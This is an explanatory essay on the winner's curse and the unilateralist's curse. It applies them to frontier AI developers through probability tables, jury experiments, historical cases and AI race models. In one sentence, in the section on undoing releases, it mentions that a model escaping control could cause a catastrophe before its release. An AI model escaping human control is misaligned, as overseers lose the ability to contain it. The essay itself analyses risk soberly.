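In Jehiel's example, half of possible businesses are lucrative and half are poor. Suppose a lucrative one brings in 100, a poor one brings in nothing, and either costs 60 to open. Each investor gets a rough impression of each business. A lucrative one looks good half the time and medium half the time, while a poor one looks medium half the time and bad half the time. Investors notice different things, so their impressions are independent. A business that looks medium is equally likely to be lucrative or poor, so it brings in 50 on average, and nobody should open it for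 60.

Suppose that at first investors open only businesses that look good to them, all of which are lucrative. A newcomer who studies these successes will find that half of them look medium to them. They conclude that medium-looking businesses always succeed, and open one. As more people do this, poor businesses enter the record and reduce the optimism without eliminating it. Once everyone opens both good-looking and medium-looking businesses, two thirds of the existing businesses that look medium to a newcomer are lucrative, so investors keep expecting 67 from such businesses when new ones bring in 50 on average.

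*Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) tested the idea with 192 participants in groups of three. Each project succeeded if three ten-sided dice totalled at least 22. Participants saw only one die before deciding whether to invest €1 for a possible €3.40. A 9 gives a 36 percent chance of success and an 8 gives 28 percent, so investing is profitable on average only with a 9 or a 10, which come up 20 percent of the time. The researchers explained all the rules and showed participants a record of how other group members' projects had turned out. The table gives the share of die values on which participants chose to invest in the last five of 20 rounds.

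| Record that participants saw | Prediction if they took it at face value | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 20% | 28% |
| Only projects that others had invested in | 50% | 36% |
| The same, but one group member was a computer that backed only successes | 58% | 42% |
| Only projects that others had invested in, with everyone seeing the same die | 20% | 29% |

Participants invested too often even when they saw every project, so selection neglect cannot explain all the excess. But hiding the rejected projects raised investment by eight percentage points. Complete neglect would have raised it by 30, which suggests that people corrected for selection partly or unevenly. Adding the well-informed computer made the human investors do worse, because its successes made the record look better. The bias disappeared when everyone saw the same die, since participants could then compare projects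 judged on the same information. In a second experiment, Barron and colleagues classified the overwhelming majority of participants as at least partly naive about selection.

### What carries over to AI

Selection works the same way for AI developers, except that the lowest estimate of risk replaces the highest estimate of value. Suppose five companies make unbiased but imperfect estimates of the odds of catastrophe, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two in either direction. If their errors are independent, the most optimistic company will typically put the odds too low by a factor of about 2.2. With ten companies, the factor is 2.9. If the errors among five companies have a correlation of 0.75, selection accounts for a factor of only 1.5.

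The effect is stronger when more companies decline to build. If only the most optimistic of the five goes ahead, its estimate is too low by a factor of 2.2. If four go ahead, their estimates are too low by a factor of about 1.2 on average. If all five do, selection doesn't bias the average estimate, though the most optimistic company's is still too low by a factor of 2.2. The count of those who declined should also include people who might have founded a company but thought it too dangerous.

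These figures assume that the companies are estimating the same risk. If one has better safety methods than the others, its lower estimate may be correct for its own system. Kagel notes that most auctions similarly mix common and private value, as when a buyer hopes to resell a painting but also loves it. But even a company with no rivals will tend to expect too much of a safety method if it chose the most promising of several, for the reason Tong and colleagues give.

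Selection neglect may also affect how people read the history of technology. Some people are reassured by earlier technologies that caused alarm but turned out well, yet these are mostly technologies that somebody thought safe enough to build. The ones that everybody rejected are missing from the record, and some of them might have gone badly. It is uncertain how much this matters for AI, since developers judge their systems by direct tests as well as by precedent.

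The comparison with auctions has other limits. An auction has one winner, whereas several companies can build powerful AI at once. Optimistic bidders bid more and so pay more if they win, but a developer doesn't pay more for having a low estimate of the risk. Bidders in laboratory experiments also had dozens of chances to learn from their losses, and those who ran out of money had to stop. Developers can learn from small accidents, but they cannot learn to avoid catastrophes through repeated trial and error.

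The most important difference between auctions and AI development is that the winner of an auction bears the loss from overpaying, while most of the loss from an AI catastrophe would fall on the public. Hansen and Lott's explanation, that bidders overbid because their losses are limited, failed in the laboratory because nearly all the bidders had enough of their own money at stake. AI developers don't have enough at stake to cover the losses from a catastrophe, so the explanation could still apply to them.

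## The unilateralist's curse and the number of actors

Bostrom and colleagues apply the statistics of the auction to agents who all want what is best for everyone, instead of to rival bidders. Their model shows how quickly the chance of a harmful act grows with the number of agents who could carry it out.

### The model

Suppose that N agents can each carry out some act, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The act's value for the common good, V*, is the same whoever does it. Each agent's estimate of this value equals V* plus an independent random error. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero and otherwise does nothing.

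If V* is below zero, nobody should act. An agent makes a mistake only if its error is larger than −V*, which is enough to make the harmful act look good. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. One agent holds back with probability F(−V*), and all N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The probability that at least one of them acts is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the agents' errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. V* is therefore measured in units of the typical error, so an act with a V* of −1 does about as much harm as the size of a typical error. The table shows the chance that at least one agent carries out a harmful act.

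| True value | 1 agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents | Agents needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 52% | 77% | 84% | 98% | 2 |
| −1 | 16% | 29% | 50% | 58% | 82% | 4 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 8.8% | 11% | 21% | about 30 |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | over 500 |

The curse is strongest in close cases, though very close cases do little damage because the act is only slightly harmful. Five agents will probably carry out an act with a value of −1, but will almost never carry out one with a value of −3. The expected loss with five agents, which is the harm multiplied by the chance that the act happens, is 0.42 at a value of −0.5, 0.58 at −1, 0.22 at −2 and 0.02 at −3. Leaving an act to individual judgement therefore causes the greatest expected loss when the act is about as harmful as the typical error.

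In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas prove that the probability that someone acts (P) approaches 1 as the number of agents (N) grows, unless errors have a maximum size. If nobody could be wrong by more than 2, nobody would take an action with a value of −3, however many agents there were.

The reassuring figures for plainly bad acts depend on the assumption that errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. But people sometimes misplace a decimal point or overlook the main danger. If each agent had an independent 1 percent chance of a blunder big enough to make a terrible act look good, at least one agent would carry it out about 5 percent of the time in a group of five and 18 percent of the time in a group of 20.

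### Bias and accuracy

The agents in the model are neither selfish nor biased, but their underestimates of the act's value have no effect, because an agent who thinks the act is terrible can only refrain from it.

Biased estimates would change these probabilities. If all the agents are too optimistic, even a single agent may be likely to act wrongly, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Pessimism reduces the risk, but it has to be strong to offset the effect of having several agents. If five agents each underestimate an act by 0.5 on average, the chance that at least one of them carries out an act with a value of −1 falls from 58 percent to 29 percent. To reduce it to 16 percent, the chance for a single unbiased agent, each would have to underestimate the act by about 0.8.

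Better estimates help more. Halving everyone's errors has the same effect as doubling V* from −1 to −2. With five agents, it cuts the chance that at least one acts from 58 percent to 11 percent.

When some agents are more accurate than others, the least accurate one tends to be the one that acts. Suppose four careful agents have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a careless one has errors with a standard deviation of 2. Each careful agent mistakes an act with a value of −1 for a beneficial one only 2.3 percent of the time, but the careless one does so 31 percent of the time. Somebody acts in 37 percent of cases, and the careless agent is among those who act in more than four fifths of them, even though its errors are as often too low as too high. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay for people who campaign on behalf of AI systems that might have minds,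 adds that error-prone agents will probably also carry out the act badly. The act's value then depends on who does it, and the harm is greater than in the basic model.

### Correlated errors

If the five agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of them carries out an act with a value of −1 falls from 58 percent to about 41 percent, roughly the same as for three independent agents. At a correlation of 0.75, the chance is about a third. If all five share the same error, it is 16 percent, the same as for one agent.

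The N in the formula is therefore closer to a count of independent judgements than to a count of organisations. Ten laboratories that rely on the same safety study may count as only two or three agents. A single laboratory that reconsiders a rejected project whenever its leadership changes adds a new judgement each time, and the project goes ahead if any one of them is favourable.

### How many must agree

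Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) shows that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of this theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to rise further above it.

The next table applies different rules to the same five agents, whose errors are independent. The harmful act has a value of −1 and the good one a value of +1.

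| Who must favour the act | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Any two agents | 18% | 99.7% |
| One agent chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| The average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five agents | under 0.1% | 42% |

Requiring a second agent to agree removes most of the danger in a group of five, but it helps less as the group grows. With ten agents, at least two will favour the harmful act 49 percent of the time. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes this as a more general form of the curse, in which a project needs only a few supporters and they come from the most optimistic members of a large group.

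The last row shows the curse in reverse, with somebody wrongly blocking the good act 58 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, a dead god whom the underworld would release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess did not weep, so he stayed dead.

They also discuss the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Members often defend their vetoes by appealing to the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements on the grounds that it would hinder peace talks. But permanent members also have national interests, so their vetoes reflect differences in values as well as beliefs, and the model covers only differences in beliefs.

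When any one agent can act alone, a good act is very unlikely to go undone. Whether that is worth the extra harmful acts depends on how common each kind is. If acts with values of +1 and −1 are equally common, the average gain per opportunity is 0.34 with one or two agents, 0.21 with five and 0.09 with ten. But if more than about 73 percent of the acts are good, five agents do better than one. If the harmful acts do ten times as much damage but are no easier to recognise, that threshold rises to 96 percent.

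The curse is milder for acts that people can undo. Bostrom and colleagues note that even then, reversing mistakes wastes resources, some of the harm may occur before anyone notices it, and agents who disagree may keep undoing each other's work.

### Whether people act on their own estimates

The formula assumes that agents follow their own estimates and ignore what other agents' inaction suggests. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a blog post that applies earlier work on juries by Feddersen and Pesendorfer, shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

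Suppose that 15 scientists could each publish the same paper, which is equally likely to be good or harmful, and that each scientist's impression of it is right 75 percent of the time. If the paper is harmful and they all follow their impressions, at least one of them will publish it 99 percent of the time. But a scientist's decision matters only if the other 14 stay silent. If those 14 are following their impressions, they must all think the paper is harmful. One favourable impression should not outweigh 14 unfavourable ones, so a rational scientist would stay silent too.

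However, if everyone reasons like this, everyone stays silent whatever they think. The silence of the other 14 is then no evidence about the paper, so each scientist should go back to following their own impression. The post resolves this with a strategy in which scientists with a favourable impression publish only about 15 percent of the time. Under this strategy, a harmful paper gets published 43 percent of the time and a good one goes unpublished 18 percent of the time. Rational agents are much safer than naive ones, but they still do far worse than a majority vote would.

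Experiments on juries come close to a direct test, because any juror can block a conviction that must be unanimous. A vote to convict then matters only if everyone else votes the same way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave each member of a three- or six-person group private information about the equivalent of a defendant's guilt. When conviction had to be unanimous, a large fraction of those whose information pointed to innocence still voted to convict. This is roughly what theory predicts for jurors who take the others' votes into account.

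The theory predicted the verdicts less accurately. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had argued that this kind of voting could make unanimous juries convict more innocent people than majority voting would, but Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that unanimous juries convicted fewer. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries and a higher standard of proof, found that people adjust their votes, but generally less than the theory predicts.

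These results suggest that the basic formula somewhat overstates the curse, at least for people who understand their situation. But a juror knows how many others are voting, while someone with a dangerous discovery may not know that others have made it too and chosen to keep quiet. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* refers to evidence that people in policy, AI research, medicine and law tend to reason in the way that produces the curse.

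### Rabbits in Australia

Bostrom and colleagues' clearest example of a harmful unilateral act is the release of rabbits in Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported about two dozen, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". Their descendants devastated farmland across the continent. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, and Austin's decision alone was enough to impose them on everybody.

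Genetic evidence strongly supports the claim that one release was enough. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) compared DNA from rabbits in Australia, New Zealand, Britain and France. Of 62 rabbits from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single genetic group, despite coming from places thousands of kilometres apart. Their genetic diversity declined with distance from Austin's estate, as it would if they had spread from there. Their closest British relatives were in the south-west of England, where Austin's family had caught the wild rabbits they sent him.

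In other respects the case fits the model badly. Alves and colleagues cite records of more than 90 earlier importations, at least 30 percent of them reported as releases into the wild, so Austin was not a lone optimist among people who had held back. The earlier rabbits were mostly domestic animals that died out or stayed near where people released them. Austin's were partly wild and probably better adapted to outdoor life, so the value of the act depended on who did it and with which rabbits. Austin also wanted the rabbits for hunting on his own estate, which was a private motive rather than a concern for the common good.

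The case is better evidence that repeated attempts are dangerous. Each one was another chance to bring in the wrong kind of rabbit, and seven decades of mostly harmless importations would have made Austin's estimate look reasonable.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The motives in the second case are closer to those in the model. In the late 1970s only four or five governments had the hydrogen bomb, and all kept its design secret. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, pieced the design together for The Progressive, an American magazine whose editors thought that secrecy prevented proper public debate about nuclear weapons. One academic who saw a draft urged the editors not to publish it and then sent it to the government. Even Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, told Morland that bomb designs should stay secret.

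The government went to court, and the judge temporarily banned publication. In his ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) wrote that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions" on the matter. Both sides said they were serving the public and opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. The editor was "totally convinced" that the article would benefit the country, while Warren thought it would damage the magazine's own cause. This case is much closer to a pure belief gap than Austin's hunting, although the governments that kept the secret also had a military interest in doing so.

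Plenty of other people could have acted. In a recording from Minnesota Public Radio (1979), the magazine's editor said that a Milwaukee Sentinel reporter who had no contact with the magazine had spent a week in public libraries and published an article on thermonuclear weapons. The court order prevented the editor from saying whether that article was accurate.

It is much harder to say whether publication was a mistake, and Bostrom and colleagues leave that open. Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But it might have helped a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a bomb sooner. If the design was as easy to work out as the magazine maintained, another description did little harm, and V* was close to zero.

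Warren decided partly by comparing the two possible errors. A wrongful ban would restrict free speech, which a later court could restore, while wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war. But the ban applied to only one of the people who could publish a design. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from a computer programmer who had worked out a cruder design from public sources without seeing Morland's article. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive published the article in its November issue.

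## Whether an optimistic developer should defer to others

The editors of The Progressive knew that well-informed people thought their article dangerous, and they published it anyway. Bostrom and colleagues think that people in that position should be slower to act. Under their principle of conformity, anyone who wants to serve the common good and could carry out or block an act alone should become less ready to do so, by just enough that the group no longer acts, or blocks, too often. They can do this by sharing their reasoning with the others, adjusting their estimates to allow for the chance that they are the optimist, or keeping their estimates and letting the group decide.

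### Sharing reasons and correcting the estimate

If the company with the 2 percent estimate in the earlier example showed its reasoning to the other four, somebody might spot an error. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that agents may not know who else could act, and that explaining the case for publishing a dangerous discovery can mean disclosing it. AI companies may have a similar problem if the evidence that a model is safe reveals how they built it. People also often still disagree after hearing the same facts and arguments.

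An agent that can't consult the others can still correct its estimate of an act's value, much as a careful bidder does. Its decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so it should estimate the value on the assumption that everyone else judged the act less favourably. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this correction for a case where the true values of possible acts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agents' errors are independent and follow the same distribution.

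A lone agent in this case should act on any estimate above zero, but if there are two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54. An agent whose estimate is exactly 0.54 should at first expect a value of 0.27, because possible acts are worth zero on average and that average deserves as much weight as the estimate. If the other agent holds back, that agent's estimate must be below 0.54, and taking this into account lowers the expected value by another 0.27, to zero.

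With four agents the threshold is about 1, and with five it is about 1.13. Five agents who use the 1.13 threshold carry out an act with a value of −1 8 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent if they follow their uncorrected estimates. But the threshold also makes them miss an act with a value of +1 about 5 percent of the time.

To find the right threshold, agents need to know how many others there are, how accurate they are and whether they are making the same correction. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, but even the perfectly rational scientists in its model often publish a harmful paper.

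When several AI companies are building at once, each may take the others' activity as a sign that they consider the risk acceptable, even though those companies may be building only because their rivals are. Correcting for the curse also assumes that an act has the same value whoever carries it out, and a developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rivals' will reject that assumption. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, such a developer becomes keener to race the more it fears catastrophe.

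### Letting the group decide

Bostrom and colleagues sum up the remaining option as "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer who takes it can still believe the critics are wrong, but builds only if the group agrees.

Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as letting only the tallest person able to carry out an act decide whether to do it. Tall people are no more likely than others to be optimists, so the group acts no more readily than a single unbiased agent would. But the decision then depends on one person's judgement, and hardly anyone would accept the rule. A majority vote draws on everyone's judgement, and a single wild estimate can't decide the outcome.

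The table compares the options for five agents under the same assumptions as before. It gives each option's average gain as a share of what the agents would gain if they always knew an act's true value.

| How the five agents decide | Share of the possible gain | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 53% | Nothing |
| One arbitrary member decides | 71% | Agreement on who decides |
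| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | 83% | Knowledge of the others' number and accuracy |
| They take a majority vote | 88% | A yes or no from each |
| They average their estimates | 91% | An honest figure from each |

Voting is nearly as good as averaging, although each agent gives only a yes or no. Agents who can't hold a vote can imagine one and act only if they think most of the others would approve. Imagining a vote helps only if the optimists realise they are unusually optimistic.

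Scientists have sometimes paused research together. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to this until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. Following existing laws or customs is simpler where suitable ones exist. But national laws can't settle a matter that affects the whole world, because the country most optimistic about a risky project is the most likely to allow it.

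### Who gets a vote

In their basic proposal, Bostrom and colleagues give a vote to everyone able to carry out the act. They acknowledge that this group, though usually easy to identify, leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the act was a bad idea. This problem would be severe in a vote among AI companies.

Suppose that ten groups could have founded AI companies, and that the five with the most favourable estimates did so. The companies now vote on an act with a value of −1. A majority will favour it whenever at least three of the ten groups overestimated its value enough to think it beneficial, which happens 20 percent of the time. Five groups picked at random would approve it only 3 percent of the time, and a majority of all ten would do so about 0.2 percent of the time. If the companies were the five most favourable of 20 groups, they would approve it 64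 percent of the time, which is more often than the act would happen if five randomly chosen groups could each act alone.

The example is exaggerated, because people also stay out of AI for lack of money or interest. But it shows that a unanimous vote by AI companies could be weak evidence that an act is safe.

One remedy is to give a vote to everyone competent to judge the matter, or to everyone it affects. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who could carry out an act. Two of them favour it, but nearly all of the millions it would affect oppose it. It seems wrong for the two to prevail. However, outsiders may lack relevant information, and Bostrom and colleagues note in their 2013 version that insiders can't always share it safely. They suggest that insiders could instead imagine how outsiders would vote if they had that information.

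There is also a case for denying a vote to some of those capable of carrying out a project. If one of five countries intends to go ahead whatever the result, the other four may reasonably exclude it from the vote, since only they are giving up some of their freedom to decide. The same would apply to an AI company that wanted a say in whether its rivals paused but did not intend to pause itself.

### What better evidence justifies

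Developers often know things their critics don't, such as the results of unpublished safety tests. Philosophers usually begin with a simpler case, in which two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that each should give the other's conclusion as much weight as their own.

Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race, and each is confident that a different horse won. If you could reasonably be 70 percent sure of being right whenever you two disagreed, after enough races you could be almost certain that you were the better judge, without ever finding out who had won. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that you should think you and your friend are equally likely to be right.

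Some philosophers hold that people who have in fact judged the evidence correctly may keep their opinion, whoever disagrees (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Disagreement*, 2018). This gives a developer little guidance, because a developer that has misjudged the evidence will also think it has judged correctly.

Elga has a more useful rule for people who have extra evidence. Suppose you trust a weather forecaster's judgement but have secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain. If she puts the chance of rain at 5 percent, you should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her figure or ignore it.

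Suppose that outside experts put the risk from a new AI system at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, while the developer puts it at 2 percent. The developer also has an unpublished test result. Its system passed a test that safe systems are five times as likely to pass as dangerous ones. If the experts knew this, they should lower the odds to 1 to 20, a risk of about 5 percent. A developer that trusts their judgement should therefore also put the risk at 5 percent, and if the highest acceptable risk is 3 percent, as in the earlier example, it shouldn't build the system. If safe systems were ten times as likely to pass, the risk would fall to 2.4 percent and building would be acceptable.

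Better evidence can therefore justify going ahead against the experts' stated view, but only if it is strong enough that it would change their minds. Showing them the test is safer than guessing their reaction, since a developer may too easily assume that its critics would be persuaded. The critics may also have evidence that the developer lacks. The philosopher Richard Feldman imagines two people looking out of the same window, one of whom seems to see the dean standing outside while the other sees nobody. Neither can share their experience, so private evidence gives neither a reason to think that they are the one who is right.

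Disagreements about AI are messier than this, because people who disagree about the risk often disagree about many related questions too. Elga describes a parallel case in which Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and most related moral questions. Ann thinks Beth is usually wrong on such questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as equally likely to be right about abortion, and Elga accepts that she need not give Beth's view equal weight. A developer might similarly think its critics misunderstand how AI systems learn and how much tests reveal about them.

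This could become an excuse for listening only to fellow optimists. Elga replies that people don't always share the opinions of their political or scientific allies. If you think a friend who differs from you a little on related questions is almost as likely as you to judge a new one correctly, you should give that friend's view real weight. Elga's rule still requires people to defer far more than they usually do. The number of critics also matters. If 99 people you consider as reliable as yourself have independently reached a different answer, theirs is almost certainly better than yours. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, agreement may count for less among people with a shared background.

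A developer who can't tell which side is right about the risk can suspend judgement, but must still either build or not build. One advantage of letting the group decide is that the developer can agree to wait without first settling who is the better judge.

### Whether history favours acting alone

People who defied general opinion have often turned out to be right. In their 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they call "embarrassing". The published version leaves out Galileo but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. They suggest that a vote might have favoured the leak if it had included outsiders as well as Ellsberg's colleagues. An employee who wants to reveal a danger at an AI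 company might also lose a vote limited to colleagues.

Bostrom and colleagues offer two explanations of how acting alone could have done good overall even if the principle is sound. One is luck. People's unwise bets over the centuries may have amounted to a single large bet that science and innovation would benefit humanity, which they won. Winning a long series of separate unwise bets seems unlikely. The luck explanation is possible but hard to test, since someone could dismiss any good record in the same way.

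The other explanation is that people used to defer far too much to authority, so the unilateralist's curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. In that case, adopting the principle today would help only if that deference has faded. Bostrom and colleagues think it largely has in science, because scientists now win prizes for being original.

In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, David Hornbein argues that long-standing pressures against acting alone are still strong. People conform by reflex, stay loyal to their friends and fear losing funding or promotion. Finding a better way of doing things is also hard, and a general rule against acting alone would slow progress further. Hornbein's examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands.

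Tubman is a poor counterexample, because the principle covers only people who are trying to serve the common good, and slaveholders were not. One of Hornbein's readers makes a similar point about Galileo and Ellsberg. Semmelweis is a better counterexample, since his opponents presumably wanted their patients to live. But if he had been wrong, doctors would have wasted some time washing their hands. Even if acts like his have a good record, we can infer little from it about acts whose failure could be irreversible and worldwide.

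Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, need particular caution, but wants people who oppose an act to point to specific harms rather than to a general rule. That is reasonable, but in AI, optimists and pessimists disagree about how likely the specific harm is. The pressures Hornbein describes also don't seem to hold AI developers back very much, since investors have put billions of dollars into them.

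### Where other safeguards are missing

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for development, because later testing exists to catch such dangers. Entrepreneurs are likely to be too optimistic about their own ideas, but society benefits when many of them try.

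The curse matters more when no later safeguard will catch a mistake. Armstrong gives the example of leaded petrol, whose designer should have taken much more care because governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to control pollution. Researchers who experimented with making flu viruses more dangerous did have safety reviews, but these were designed for ordinary research, and some reviewers had much the same priorities as the researchers. Very rare disasters also leave little data, so people have to rely on theory and their estimates differ more widely. The most optimistic estimate is then more likely to be badly wrong.

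Armstrong urges extra caution about small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and says future AI involves all three. He thinks large technology companies have more reason to worry than small ones, because they can release a product to huge numbers of people at once, and a popular product is hard to ban afterwards. In his view, they may still go ahead, but they shouldn't rely on their own first judgement.

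## Whether the most optimistic developer sets the pace in frontier AI

AI development only partly fits the basic form of the unilateralist's curse, in which several independent agents each decide once whether to take an irreversible action.

### How well the industry fits the model

Few companies can train a frontier model, and fewer still can match the best one at any moment. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. By May OpenAI had a model about as good. The unilateralist's curse is mild when only one or two companies have a capability. But more companies reach any given level of capability over time, so one company's restraint protects the world only until a less cautious company catches up.

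The companies' judgements are also far from independent. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. Many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The companies' errors are therefore probably correlated, which weakens the curse.

Still, people can draw different conclusions from the same tests, including optimistic ones when the evidence is weak. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies have also given ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

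Developers can undo some releases by cutting off access, since customers usually reach a frontier model over the internet. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that in June 2026, American export controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models. But nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it up, are public or stolen. Withdrawing a model also can't reverse a catastrophe it has already caused, and a model that escapes control could cause one before its release.

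The worst mismatch is that developers make many decisions rather than one. They choose when to start training, how long to test and who gets early access, then make the same choices again a few months later for the next model. Even the rules change quickly. Anthropic revised its policy three times in April and May 2026. For a company already at the frontier, optimism therefore mostly affects how fast it moves.

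### How optimism becomes speed

Suppose two labs finish equally dangerous models on the same day. Each keeps testing and improving its model until its own estimate of the risk of catastrophe is under 5 percent, and each month of this work cuts the risk by a fifth. One lab starts with an estimate of 10 percent and the other with 40 percent.

| Months of testing | Optimistic lab's estimate | Cautious lab's estimate |
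|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 16.4% |
| 9 | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 4.3% |

The optimistic lab releases its model after 4 months and the cautious lab after 10. If the cautious lab's estimate of 40 percent was right, the first release carries a risk of about 16 percent, more than three times what either lab would knowingly accept. If the optimistic lab's estimate of 10 percent was right, the cautious lab spends six extra months reducing the risk from 4 percent to 1 percent, while everyone waits for the benefits. If the labs had averaged their starting estimates, both would have released after 8 months, at a risk of 6.7 percent if the cautious lab was right and 1.7 percent if the optimistic lab was.

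Each doubling of the starting estimate adds about three months of testing, so a lab whose estimate is four times higher tests for about six months longer. If the optimistic lab had finished its model seven months after the cautious one, the cautious lab would have released first, so optimism speeds up the first release only if the optimistic lab doesn't finish its model too long after the cautious one.

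The cautious lab must also decide what to do when its rival releases a model in month 4. If the two models would fail for unrelated reasons, waiting still reduces the risk. By the cautious lab's estimate, releasing its own model immediately would raise the total risk from 16 percent to 30 percent, while waiting until month 10 would raise it only to 20 percent. If both models would fail for the same reason, the rival's release has already exposed the world to that risk, and waiting achieves very little. In either case, the lab may lose customers and influence while it waits.

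### How a rival's optimism makes a careful leader hurry

Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of an AI race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster destroys everything of value to all the teams. Enmity, e, measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

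Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level lower than the leader's by at least Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it, where s is the leader's safety, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can afford to raise its safety until these are equal, which happens at

s = Δ/e

If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose full safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Leads shrink as more teams compete. If capabilities are random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the average risk of disaster is 42 percent with two teams and 67 percent with five. Bova and colleagues also note that the risk can rise when teams learn more about their positions in the race.

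All the teams in this model agree about the danger, but the same logic applies if they disagree. Suppose the second team thinks every risk of disaster is a tenth smaller than it really is. Overtaking looks more attractive to that team, so the leader has to cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.29 to stay ahead. If the second team underestimates every risk by a fifth, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, where the second team couldn't overtake even with no safety. The leader knows the true risk throughout, but it speeds up because a less cautious rival would otherwise overtake it, so an optimist can set the pace even from second place.

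The levels of risk are extreme because a team with no safety is certain to cause a disaster, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulate competitors among whom successful behaviour spreads, and their result is more hopeful. Unsafe development becomes much rarer when a few developers have far more connections than the rest. However, a disaster in their model harms only the developers who took the risk, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful than a shared catastrophe would.

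### When rivals would agree to pause

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race between two equally safe developers. They compete for a prize V. Deploying an AI costs I and works safely with probability π, and if it fails, both developers lose D. When the loser of the race gets nothing, the expected payoffs are

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

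second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe reduces both payoffs equally, so it doesn't affect the choice, and going first is better whenever πV is greater than I. If deployment costs 1 and is safe 80 percent of the time, developers race for any prize above 1.25, however large the loss from a catastrophe. But deployment is worth the risk only for a prize above 6.25 if the loss would be 20, or above 26.25 if it would be 100.

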